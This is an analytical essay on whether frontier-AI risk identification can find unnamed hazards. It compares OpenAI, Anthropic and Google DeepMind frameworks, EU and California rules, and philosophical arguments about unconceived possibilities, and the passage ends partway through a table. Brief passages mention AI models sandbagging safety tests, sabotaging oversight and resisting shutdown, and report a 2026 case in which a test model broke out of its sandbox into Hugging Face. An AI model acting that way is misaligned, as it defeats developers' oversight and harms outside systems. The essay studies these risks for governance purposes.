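# Whether risk identification for frontier AI can find hazards no one has named

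## Hazards, hazard lists and what completeness means

Hazard identification is the stage of risk management when people work out what could go wrong with a system, before they judge how likely it is and decide what to do about it. Nuclear, aviation and oil companies have done it for decades. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) now do a version of it for catastrophic harm. They list a few dangers, of which help with biological weapons is the standard example, build tests for each one, and prepare safeguards in case a model scores too high on a test.

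All of this depends on somebody having thought of the danger first. If harm comes by a route that nobody listed, nobody will have built a test for it, and a safeguard will stop it only by luck or because the safeguard is very general. Safety engineers, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several ways to deal with this problem. Their proposals have different aims, and evidence for one can look like evidence for another, so the terms need careful definition.

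### Hazards, risk and lists

The usual starting point is ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the guide's definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Other writers define hazards differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls any event or activity that could cause harm a hazard, while *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) applies the word to conditions. Writers even disagree about goal misspecification, where developers train a system towards an objective that differs from what they wanted. Feakins and colleagues call it a well-established hazard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*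 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) instead classes mis-specified objectives as "risk sources", a wider category. It follows an ISO vocabulary in which a hazard has some inherently harmful property, as high voltage or a pathogen does.

The wide sense of "hazard" suits AI better, since much of what worries people about AI is not harmful in itself. Here, a hazard is any possible source of harm. It is *named* once someone has described it well enough for another person to look for it or guard against it. A *hazard list* is the finite set of named hazards that a procedure produces or a company tracks. Safety engineers keep such lists as hazard logs or risk registers.

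Why the list matters so much is clearest from a definition of risk that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981 and that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI. On their account a description of risk has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. An analyst who wants a single figure for expected harm can multiply likelihood by consequence for each scenario and add up the results:

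expected harm = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here p is the probability of a scenario, c is the size of the harm, and n is the number of scenarios the analyst wrote down. A scenario that nobody wrote down adds nothing to the sum, however much harm it may do.

In AI, the list is usually part of a *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed a commitment to publish them. Much of the content consists of if-then commitments, in which the developer says it will take a certain precaution if a model shows a certain capability. Most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, though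 the choice of risks varies by company.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tracks four hazards: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, a model that sabotages the developer's oversight, and mass manipulation of voters.

Suppose a fifth exists. Thousands of hospitals and pharmacies let copies of the company's model order their drugs. Deliveries of an antibiotic start arriving a day or two late. Each copy orders a little extra, takes the jump in everyone else's orders as a sign that the shortage is getting worse, and orders more. Within a week most of the country's stock is in the wrong storerooms and patients are dying. No copy has disobeyed an instruction or done anything that would look odd on its own.

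### Missing from the list, and missing from whose list

The fifth hazard could be absent for different reasons. The safety team may have thought of it, argued about it, and left it out because it seemed unlikely or hard to test. That makes it a *known omission*. A known omission may be a serious mistake, but correcting it doesn't require a discovery, and the company owes an explanation for leaving the hazard out.

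*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores whether a developer documents and justifies the risks it excludes. It separately scores whether the developer commits to open-ended red-teaming, in which skilled people probe a model without a fixed target, to find risks that are not on the list. One framework got 0% on both because its developer had left out nuclear and radiological risks, AI research and manipulation without explanation, and had no procedure for finding new risks.

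Or perhaps nobody on the safety team thought of the drug orders. Then it matters who else did. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to surprises in the oil industry prepared with the risk researcher Terje Aven, insists on asking for whom something is unknown, and when. In the example there are at least three possibilities:

- An engineer in customer support has seen strange spikes in orders and filed a ticket. The hazard is unnamed to the safety team only, and the remedy is better internal communication.
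- Someone outside the company has described it. (Researchers who study supply chains have long known that human buyers can amplify small fluctuations in this way, so this is plausible.) The hazard is unnamed to the organisation, and the company could learn of it by reading or by hiring the right person.
- No one anywhere has described it. Only this is an *unnamed hazard* in the full sense, and no amount of asking around will turn up a description that does not yet exist.

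When outside testers find a danger that a developer overlooked, that is good evidence that the developer should use outside testers. It is much weaker evidence that outside testers can find dangers everyone has overlooked, since they may have known about this kind of danger before they began testing.

People can also name a hazard and then wrongly dismiss it. According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, engineers accepted until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this, but they used too little gas. Later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open. A more imaginative search for hazards would not have corrected the error, because it came from how the experiments were done.

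### Levels of description

Whether a hazard has a name depends partly on how specifically one describes it. If the invented company added a fifth entry, "loss of control", to its list, that entry would arguably cover the drug orders, because the copies have changed the supply of antibiotics in a way no human wanted. But a team that reads "loss of control" will probably test whether a model resists shutdown or copies itself to another server. Every copy in the pharmacies would pass those tests, so the new entry would make the company no safer from this hazard.

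The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico has this structure. A blowout, the uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well, is an obvious entry in any oil company's risk analysis, but the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association calls the combination of events unforeseen. The crew misjudged the results of pressure tests and failed to spot fluid entering the well, although log data showed it. The diverter could not divert the gas. Then the ram that should have cut the pipe and sealed the well also failed. The association doubts that anyone would have treated this combination as a relevant scenario beforehand. The coarse entry was still useful, because a rig has a blowout preventer only if someone has listed "blowout" as a hazard.

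Frontier frameworks raise the same issue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks developers to look both for new risk domains and for new "risk models" inside the domains they already track. Its example of a new risk model is a longer context length (the amount of text a model can handle at once) that makes the model better at unfamiliar tasks and so changes how dangerous it is in a domain already tracked. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that the coarse categories in developers' policies make unexpected risks hard to detect. That seems right, but finer categories can always be divided further.

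Calling a hazard list complete means little without saying how detailed its entries are. The single entry "AI causes harm" would make a list complete but useless, while a list that described every possible accident in as much detail as an accident report would be useful but could never be finished. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that risk taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness, and broad headings are one way this can easily happen.

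A stricter standard requires every route to serious harm to fall under an entry that leads people to a test or safeguard that works on that route. By this standard, the company's list is incomplete whether or not it includes "loss of control".

Completeness also depends on how much risk the missing hazards carry. A list may be good even if it omits forty hazards of negligible probability, but very bad if it omits one large hazard. Decision-makers need to know how much of the total risk is missing, and nuclear analysts call uncertainty about this "completeness uncertainty".

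### Naming, estimating and protecting

For the drug orders, a procedure might name the hazard, estimate how much risk comes from hazards not on the list, or protect people without anyone naming the hazard.

Suppose the four listed hazards have yearly probabilities of catastrophe of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%, and the drug hazard has a probability of 0.5%. Probabilities this small can be added with little error. The company believes it faces a yearly risk of about 1%, but the true figure is about 1.5%, so a third of the risk comes from the hazard missing from its list.

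**Naming.** An employee sets up a simulation in which 500 copies of the model order from one warehouse, delays a delivery, and sees the stock run out. The company now has a fifth entry on its hazard list, and engineers can design a test and a fix. Naming a hazard requires only one demonstration, or one argument that a critic can check. But the company learns very little about how many other hazards remain. Its reported risk also rises from 1% to 1.5%, although the actual danger has not increased.

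Suppose instead that nobody runs the simulation, and the company estimates the risk from its records. It finds 40 serious incidents and near misses over three years, of which 8 matched no entry on its list at the time. It infers that the list captures about 80% of the risk, divides 1% by 0.8, and reports 1.25%.

This estimate is an improvement on 1% and might justify a larger safety margin or a delayed release, but it is still too low and gives the engineers nothing to test. The calculation assumes that the records are representative and that rare catastrophes are missing from the list about as often as ordinary incidents are, and neither assumption is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that searching for risks and finding none does not imply that the risks are low, since red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources.

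A weaker alternative to estimation is to acknowledge the gap without putting a number on it. Derbyshire and Aven (2024) argue in *Out of sight but still in mind* that a risk assessment reflects what its assessors know and so draws attention towards what is known. They want assessments to include "unknowledge", what the assessors do not know, as a separate component. That would at least stop readers from taking the company's 1% as the whole risk, though they still wouldn't know how far above 1% the true risk is.

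**Protecting.** The company can suspend every copy of the model within an hour. Hospitals keep two weeks of stock on site and have staff who can place orders by telephone. Nobody arranged these measures with runaway ordering in mind, but together they would reduce its effects from a catastrophe to about a week of disruption.

The evidence needed here is whether the safeguard works across many kinds of failure, including kinds its designers did not consider. A staged release, in which 1% of customers get the model first, can be used without naming a hazard. It fails against the drug hazard, however, because a few copies scattered among human buyers do not set each other off, so the trial shows no problem. Safeguards that need no named hazard still depend on what the hazard is like. Staged release works only if trouble shows up at small scale, and the suspension switch works only if trouble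 develops slowly and someone notices it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a set of practices including staged release, continuous monitoring and defence in depth can mitigate "some unexpected risks". Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster.

Such protection is hard to measure. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association uses the term resilience for a system's ability to absorb disruption, without first defining the event that causes it. It then asks how anyone could measure how well a body would cope with illnesses that nobody knows about today. Looking at how a system coped with past surprises, or testing it with staged ones, gives only a partial answer.

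### The known/unknown matrix

Many discussions of this subject begin with a 2002 news briefing at which Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, distinguished known knowns, known unknowns (things we know we do not know) and unknown unknowns (things we do not know we do not know). Engineers were already using these terms in the 1950s, according to *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016). Later writers added "unknown knowns" to complete a two-by-two grid.

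The grid is a decent prompt for a meeting. As a way of sorting hazards it has several defects, beginning with the fact that its users do not agree on the axes. Wisakanto and colleagues cross awareness of a risk with understanding of it. Marshall, Ojiako and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Unknown-Unknowns by Boosting the Risk Radar within the Risk Intelligent Organisation*, cross abstract knowledge of a type of risk with concrete evidence that an organisation is exposed to it. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, is concerned with who holds the knowledge. The fourth cell shows how far apart they end up:

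| Source | What an "unknown known" is |
|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | A risk that people understand in theory or implicitly but are not aware of, such as a blind spot in existing tests |
| Marshall and colleagues | A risk that an organisation has experienced and must manage but does not understand well in the abstract |
| Aven | Something that others know and we do not |

A second defect is that "known unknown" suggests a well-defined gap in knowledge, when the gap may contain things nobody has imagined. Faulkner and colleagues give the example of a gambler who has only ever heard of European roulette wheels, which have a single zero, and who sits down at an American table, where the wheel also has a double zero. The next number is a known unknown to him because he knows that he doesn't know it, but he has never thought of double zero as a possibility. "Loss of control" is a similar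 known unknown for a safety team that knows the heading but has imagined only some of what falls under it.

Their own scheme is more useful than the grid. For any gap in knowledge, they ask which outcomes are really possible, which ones a person has imagined, and which of the imagined ones that person considers possible. This separates two errors that people tend to lump together as surprises. One is failing to imagine a real possibility, as the gambler did. The other is imagining one but wrongly ruling it out, as the engineers did with natural gas in the open air.

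Where a hazard falls in the matrix also depends on the observer. Marshall and colleagues note that a weapons threat can be a known known to officials with security clearance and an unknown unknown to the public. Nobody can list a specific hazard as their own "unknown unknown", because listing it would mean naming it.

The term "black swan" has also acquired more than one meaning. The writer Nassim Taleb uses it for an extreme event that nothing in the past pointed to and that people explain only afterwards. Aven applies it to unknown unknowns, to things that others know, and to events that analysts considered and judged to have negligible probability. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, would keep it for unknown unknowns because they think the wider use leads to bad risk management. Taleb treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a black swan, but others,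 as ANZSOG (the Australia and New Zealand School of Government) observes, have called them a predictable surprise. People who accept Taleb's description will want societies that can absorb shocks of any kind, while those who accept the other will want agencies to make better use of what their own staff already know.

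## How frontier developers decide which hazards to track

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frontier safety frameworks. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have explained in some detail how they decide which hazards to track. The invented hazard of the runaway drug orders is a good test of their rules, because we can ask whether each developer would track it before and after someone describes it.

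### OpenAI's search for unknown unknowns

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep running a process for finding unknown categories of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for watching for "unknown unknowns" and would propose new risk categories in a monthly report, with the evidence for and against each. A Safety Advisory Group from across the company would assess the proposals, and the company's leadership would decide, though the board could overrule them. OpenAI named outside research and the misuse it observed among its own users as inputs to this process.

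This is a reasonable way to hear about hazards that someone else has described or that have already started to cause trouble. An employee who knew about supply chains could have used it to raise the drug hazard. But OpenAI specified no step for identifying hazards that nobody had yet described. The team would have had to wait for the first signs of such a hazard, and OpenAI said it would track new categories "as they emerge".

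The same document contains another idea that could in principle cover unnamed hazards without finding them. OpenAI said it had looked for the minimal set of "tripwires" required for any catastrophic scenario it "could reasonably envision". If every route to catastrophe needs a model with at least one of four abilities, a company that monitors those four gets a warning about every route, including the ones nobody has thought of. But OpenAI could check its tripwires only against scenarios it had in mind. A tripwire also helps only if the company sets it low enough. The drug accident needs a model that can place orders by itself, which is "medium" autonomy at most on OpenAI's scale, and OpenAI allowed itself to deploy models rated "medium".

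### Five conditions for a tracked risk

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this framework and dropped the promise about unknown unknowns. It advertised the new version as having "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
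- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- *Severe*: there is a plausible threat model in which the harm reaches OpenAI's threshold, such as thousands of deaths.
- *Net new*: people could not bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once it is under way.

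An unnamed hazard fails the first condition, because nobody can identify a causal pathway to a harm that nobody has described. Measurability is a stricter condition, because testers cannot build a test that tracks a harm unless they know what the harm is and which capability leads to it.

That condition also excludes hazards that people have already described well. OpenAI put five of these into "Research Categories", which it studies without giving them the full treatment that tracked hazards get: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging (when a model performs worse on safety tests than it would in real use). OpenAI says some need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. These categories are useful, but OpenAI can add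 a hazard to them only after someone has described it.

If someone described the drug hazard to OpenAI, it would probably fail the measurability criterion, though it is plausible, severe and arguably net new. OpenAI's tests measure what a model can do, and each copy of the model has only the unremarkable ability to order medicine. The danger comes from the number of copies and their similarity. A simulation with hundreds of copies would expose the hazard, but that would test a deployment, and OpenAI's criteria require a test of a capability. OpenAI might therefore not track this hazard even after someone discovered it.

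There is still a good reason for the condition. Most of the framework consists of if-then commitments, which have no effect if nobody can tell when a model has reached the level that triggers them. The condition becomes a problem when readers mistake the tracked categories for a complete list of severe risks. OpenAI encourages this reading a little by saying in the introduction that it believes only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. OpenAI offers no argument for this belief, though a lot depends on it.

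In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework had already identified this kind of hazard, describing models that could bypass sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) and monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". By his account, what went wrong was that OpenAI underestimated the model and so was not monitoring it.

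In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It set out changes to monitoring, alignment and security, but no new way to find hazards. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it was still using the framework to classify its next model.

### Anthropic's ranking of threats

Anthropic ranks threats, whereas OpenAI sets conditions that a hazard must meet to be tracked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four threats: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel kinds of these weapons, sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations, and automated research. An appendix gives the criteria.

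Anthropic first looks for risks that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and sometimes makes a rough estimate by multiplying the two. It also looks for risks in which AI plays a clear role, beyond what other technologies contribute. It then applies "sanity checks considering historical analogies", giving lower priority to attacks that have been rare or not very damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. Finally, it considers whether work on one threat would prepare it for others, and how hard it would be to get early warning.

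Anthropic treats the difficulty of seeing a threat coming as a reason to work on prevention, whereas under OpenAI's measurability condition it may be a reason to leave the threat untracked. Anthropic also gives a full section to novel chemical and biological weapons, though it calls this an "inherently uncertain threat model". Its criteria can therefore include a poorly understood hazard, but not one that nobody has described, because nobody could say how likely or how damaging it is.

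The historical check is more worrying for new kinds of hazard. It is a sensible defence against vivid stories, which are easy to make up. But a hazard without precedent has no record to check, and the exception for "specific reasons" helps only if somebody already understands the mechanism. If Anthropic applied the same check to accidents, a sceptic could respond to the drug hazard by saying that human buyers have always over-ordered in a shortage, and that the shortages pass. The right answer is that identical copies all react at once and in the same way, but only someone who had already worked out the accident could give that answer.

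### Foreseeable paths and foreseeable risks

In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024), Google DeepMind identified "the main paths" by which a model could cause harm. It then set its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow those paths. Version 2.0 (2025) changed the phrase to "the main foreseeable paths", and version 3.1 (April 2026) kept that wording.

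The extra word probably changed nothing in practice, since Google could never have analysed a path it did not foresee, but it makes the description of the method more candid. In between, Google DeepMind (2025) added that its assessments include "systematic risk identification". A more systematic search should find more paths, but someone must still foresee a path before it can influence a threshold.

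"Foreseeable" is also a legal term. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws. It applies alongside the Preparedness Framework and covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm in four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The term "catastrophic risk" comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large property damage from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Ordering too much of an antibiotic is none of these, so this hazard falls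 outside the definition even if it is foreseeable.

In law, "foreseeable" usually means what a reasonable person in the developer's position should have anticipated, which is wider than what the developer did anticipate. This matters for hazards that others have named but the developer hasn't. A court might well find the drug accident foreseeable, given what supply-chain researchers know, even if nobody at the company had thought of it. This standard gives developers a reason to read widely and ask outsiders, but no reason to prepare for hazards that no reasonable person could have anticipated, because it doesn't cover them. A developer can list only the hazards it has foreseen, and if it should have foreseen more, people will usually establish that after an accident.

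The European Union's AI Act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects in its definition of systemic risk, but the accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a more open procedure than any of the developers' own. A company that signs the Code first lists risks that could stem from its model. It works from broad types of harm, such as harm to public health or to society as a whole, and draws on what it knows about similar models, serious incidents and near misses. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Every signatory must also assess four specified risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

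The open part of this procedure starts from kinds of harm and covers near misses, so the drug hazard could be identified after the first odd shortage, before anyone had explained the shortage. It is less clear whether companies use the open part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary under the Code, has exactly the four categories that the Code makes compulsory.

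### Persuasion as a known omission

In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion at four levels, the highest being a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its list and did not make it a Research Category either. The company said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, that it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules, and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. OpenAI has since partly restored persuasion to the list.

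In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a newsletter post from that month, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was "instantaneous or irremediable". He thought this was a mistake, because people might be unable to undo the harm if a model had persuaded them not to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, endorsed the removal, though it expressed some worry about manipulation and deception.

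By September 2025 Google DeepMind was tracking "harmful manipulation". A representative told reporters that the company had developed new tests for it, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI listed harmful manipulation too, but called its approach "exploratory", set no capability tiers, and said that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it. OpenAI most likely brought the hazard back because the EU Code requires it.

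OpenAI had described the hazard in 2023 in enough detail to grade it, and the later changes to the criteria and the law required no new discovery. The episode also suggests that whether a hazard is measurable depends partly on how much effort developers put into measuring it, since Google built tests for a hazard of this kind while OpenAI still doubted that tests were the right tool.

### The demand for an estimate of total risk

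The fullest critique of this approach is *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer (April 2025), which reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about superintelligent AI, published it as the authors' own view.

They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. The walkers need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on mines they can't yet detect. Most of the frameworks, they say, attempt the first, a few gesture at the second, and the third is "largely absent". They give OpenAI credit for mentioning unknown unknowns at all. Their complaint is that tracking new categories as they emerge does not protect anyone from a hazard that does its damage before people have identified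 it. (They were reading the 2023 version, which OpenAI replaced the same month.)

They also doubt that a minimal set of dangerous capabilities exists. A model might be able to help someone engineer a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, because it is very good at learning arbitrary skills, or because it is very good at planning and delegating. Any one of these could be enough, so a developer that watches only for knowledge of biology would miss the other two.

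Anthropic's policy at the time called for "a compelling case" that none of the threat models the company left unevaluated carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues respond that Anthropic had left out highly persuasive AI on the grounds that it was not yet well enough understood, and they point out that poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small.

They want each developer to publish numerical estimates of the total risk it is creating, including unknown unknowns, and of how reliable its safeguards are. The developer should also state how much remaining risk it will accept and explain how it reached each figure. The figures may be guesses, as long as the developer keeps revising them.

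Collman and colleagues are right that a developer should not put the risk from unknown hazards at zero, since almost any honest guess would be better. It is much less clear how to make that guess. They argue that the risks people can describe are not a representative sample of all risks, and if so, a developer can't simply scale up from its list. Without some other method, a company under commercial pressure could write down 0.01% for unknown hazards and claim to have met the demand.

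The best argument for a short list of risks is in the appendix to Anthropic's report, although Anthropic does not present it as a reply to objections. The company believes that concentrating on a few risks produces safeguards that are robust and "often partially generalizable", and that spreading its effort over many would produce worse ones. If that is right, a short list might also protect people from hazards that are not on it. Anthropic gives a possible example: the real-time filters it built against known chemical and biological weapons might help defend against novel ones, though these are similar threats. But it also says that its automatic monitoring for misuse, such as bioweapons development, is not aimed at sabotage by the model, which is another of the four risks on its list. Safeguards that don't carry over from one listed risk to another can't be relied on against an unlisted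 one, though more general measures, such as monitoring what models do inside the company, may apply more widely.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is blunter. It welcomes the end of the unknown-unknowns category, saying that it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". The post does not elaborate, but one problem is that each tracked risk had levels, with tests to show which level a model had reached, and nobody can write a test for an unknown. Mowshowitz, who wanted to keep the category, had graded one of OpenAI's 2023 models on it anyway. On a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), he gave it about 2.2, a little higher than his score for any of the four named risks. His judgement is defensible, but no test result could have changed it.

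He objects that under the new version OpenAI deals with unknown unknowns by revising the framework once they become known, when the old category was meant to treat them as a threat beforehand. OpenAI could have stopped grading unknown unknowns as a category and still kept a team that searched for new hazards and reported on them every month. In the 2025 framework it says only that it will review its categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". If OpenAI really did ignore the old promise, deleting it changed little inside the company, but outsiders can no longer ask to see what the search has found.

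## Whether a complete hazard list is possible in principle

The LessWrong post that welcomed the end of OpenAI's unknown-unknowns category called the whole idea confused. Some arguments from philosophy and economics seem to support a stronger complaint, that looking for hazards nobody has described is hopeless in principle. Whether they do depends on whether the search is meant to guarantee that a hazard list is complete or, more modestly, to discover an undescribed hazard now and then. An argument against guarantees may not rule out discovery, just as a proofreader who can't promise that a long book has no misprints can still find some.

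### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no rational or scientific method can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his two premises: the growth of knowledge affects history, and no such method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper found the second premise convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it.

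Some hazards depend on future inventions. Suppose that in 2031 an engineer invents a way for copies of a model to share what they have learned, and a flaw in it lets one copy's mistake spread to all the others. Nobody can describe that flaw today without describing the mechanism, which would amount to inventing it. So a developer cannot guarantee that its list covers everything its model might do once people connect it to technology that does not exist yet. Any list will go out of date, and faster invention will make that happen sooner.

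An article on Mises Wire objects that Popper's key step is true by definition. Nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow, but it doesn't follow that people will learn anything tomorrow that was unpredictable today. This criticism of the logic is fair, but it makes little difference to AI, where there is no sign that surprising inventions are about to stop.

A more serious limitation is that Popper's argument applies only to detailed descriptions. Someone in 1850 could not have drawn a jet engine, but could have foreseen that flying machines, if anyone built them, would sometimes fall on people. A safety team today could likewise list "errors that spread between copies", and even that coarse entry might lead engineers to keep the copies separate.

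Popper's argument also doesn't apply to hazards that need no new invention. The runaway drug orders need only models that can place orders, a late delivery and many customers. And Popper assumes that knowledge grows, so his argument can hardly show that people never discover anything. Although people can't know a discovery before they make it, they may be able to make it sooner.

### Stanford on unconceived alternatives

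If a developer tests a model for four hazards, finds no sign of them and concludes that the model is safe, the developer is reasoning by elimination. This works only if the developer has thought of every plausible hazard. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists working on fundamental theories usually have not thought of every plausible alternative.

*Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future. Part 3* (2021) recounts Stanford's historical evidence. Scientists in almost every field have repeatedly known of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence well, and later scientists have found radically different theories that fitted the same evidence equally well. When people accepted Aristotle's mechanics, for example, their evidence equally supported the mechanics of Descartes, of Newton and of present-day physics, none of which anyone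 had imagined. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of. On this view, scientists would miss important alternatives even if they spent no time listing minor variations.

Stathis Psillos, who defends scientific realism (the view that successful, mature theories are approximately true), replies that modern science is unlike the older cases. Its theories are more precise and have survived harder tests, which may leave less room for rival theories no one has imagined. Stanford answered in 2019 that today's scientists may be worse than their predecessors at thinking of radical alternatives, because funding, specialisation and the organisation of large research projects make it risky to challenge orthodoxy.

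Psillos's reply is weak for AI hazards because frontier safety frameworks are only a few years old and the systems keep changing. Stanford's answer applies better, since a team whose job is to build tests for listed hazards has little incentive to spend a year looking for unlisted ones.

Hazards differ from scientific theories, though, because an unnamed hazard may need no new theory at all. The drug accident follows from what supply-chain researchers know about ordering and what developers know about their model. Darrell Rowbottom's extension of Stanford's argument fits this case better. Rowbottom points out that scientists can also fail to think of models, predictions, methods and experiments. For more than a hundred years, physicists did not know whether classical mechanics could deal with certain phenomena, because they had not yet developed sophisticated enough models. The drug accident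 resembles a prediction that nobody has worked out from facts that various people already know.

Stanford's argument is good evidence against any guarantee that a hazard list is complete, although it is inductive and could be wrong about AI. A developer that calls its list complete should be able to explain why it has succeeded where generations of physicists failed. The argument is weak evidence that unnamed hazards can't be discovered, because in every case Stanford cites, someone eventually thought of the alternative. Stanford could only cite such cases, since alternatives that nobody ever thinks of leave no trace in the history of science. The delay is still discouraging, as Newton was born about two thousand years after Aristotle.

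### The unawareness theorem

Economists often represent uncertainty with a *state space*, a set of states that each describe one way the world might be. An event is a set of states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether such a model can include a person who is unaware of an event. By "unaware" they mean that the possibility has never occurred to her, as AIDS would not have occurred to a doctor fifty years earlier. They impose three conditions:

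- *Plausibility*: if she is unaware of an event, she does not know that it has happened, and she does not know that she does not know.
- *KU introspection*: she never knows, of any specific event, that she is unaware of it.
- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Most models add *necessitation*, meaning she knows everything that is true in all states. Dekel and colleagues proved that under these four assumptions she is never unaware of anything.

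The proof is short. Let E be the event that copies of the model use up the country's antibiotics, and suppose a safety engineer is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of her own unawareness. Plausibility then implies that she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. But by KU introspection, "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state, so by necessitation she must know it. That is a contradiction, so she cannot have been unaware of E. In symbols, K marks the states where she knows something, U the states where she is unaware of it, ¬ means "not", Ω is the set of all states and ∅ is the empty set:

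U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Weaker assumptions do not help much. Suppose we replace necessitation with the assumption that a person who knows an event also knows every event it implies. Then a person who is unaware of even one event knows nothing. Or suppose we assume only that she knows trivial truths, such as "p implies p", about things she is aware of. Then if she is unaware of one event, she is unaware of every event and again knows nothing.

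The problem arises because one set of states is supposed to describe the world as both the economist and the engineer see it. Someone who has never thought of E can't be reasoning with states that each specify whether E happens. Dekel and colleagues sketch a solution that adds subjective states in which E is neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, later built a more general model in which several people can each be unaware of different things.

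The theorem shows a limit of one type of model, and people are not models of that type. It does not show that any particular hazard list is incomplete. It also does not show whether people can discover new hazards, because nothing in the model represents a person noticing something new. The theorem is consistent with an engineer knowing that she has missed something, as long as she does not know what it is.

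It is still a useful warning about risk calculations, which often have the same structure. If a company's probabilities for its listed catastrophes and for "no catastrophe" add up to 100%, the company has assumed that its list is complete, so nothing it calculates from those figures can be evidence for that assumption.

### Lists that are complete by logic

There is an easy way to get a guarantee. Every catastrophe either has some feature or lacks it, so a list with the two entries "A" and "not A" omits nothing. The drug accident shows what this costs:

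| Entries on the list | What they leave out | What a tester can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe involving the model | Nothing | Nothing in particular |
| Someone intended it; nobody intended it | Nothing | Look for accidents as well as misuse |
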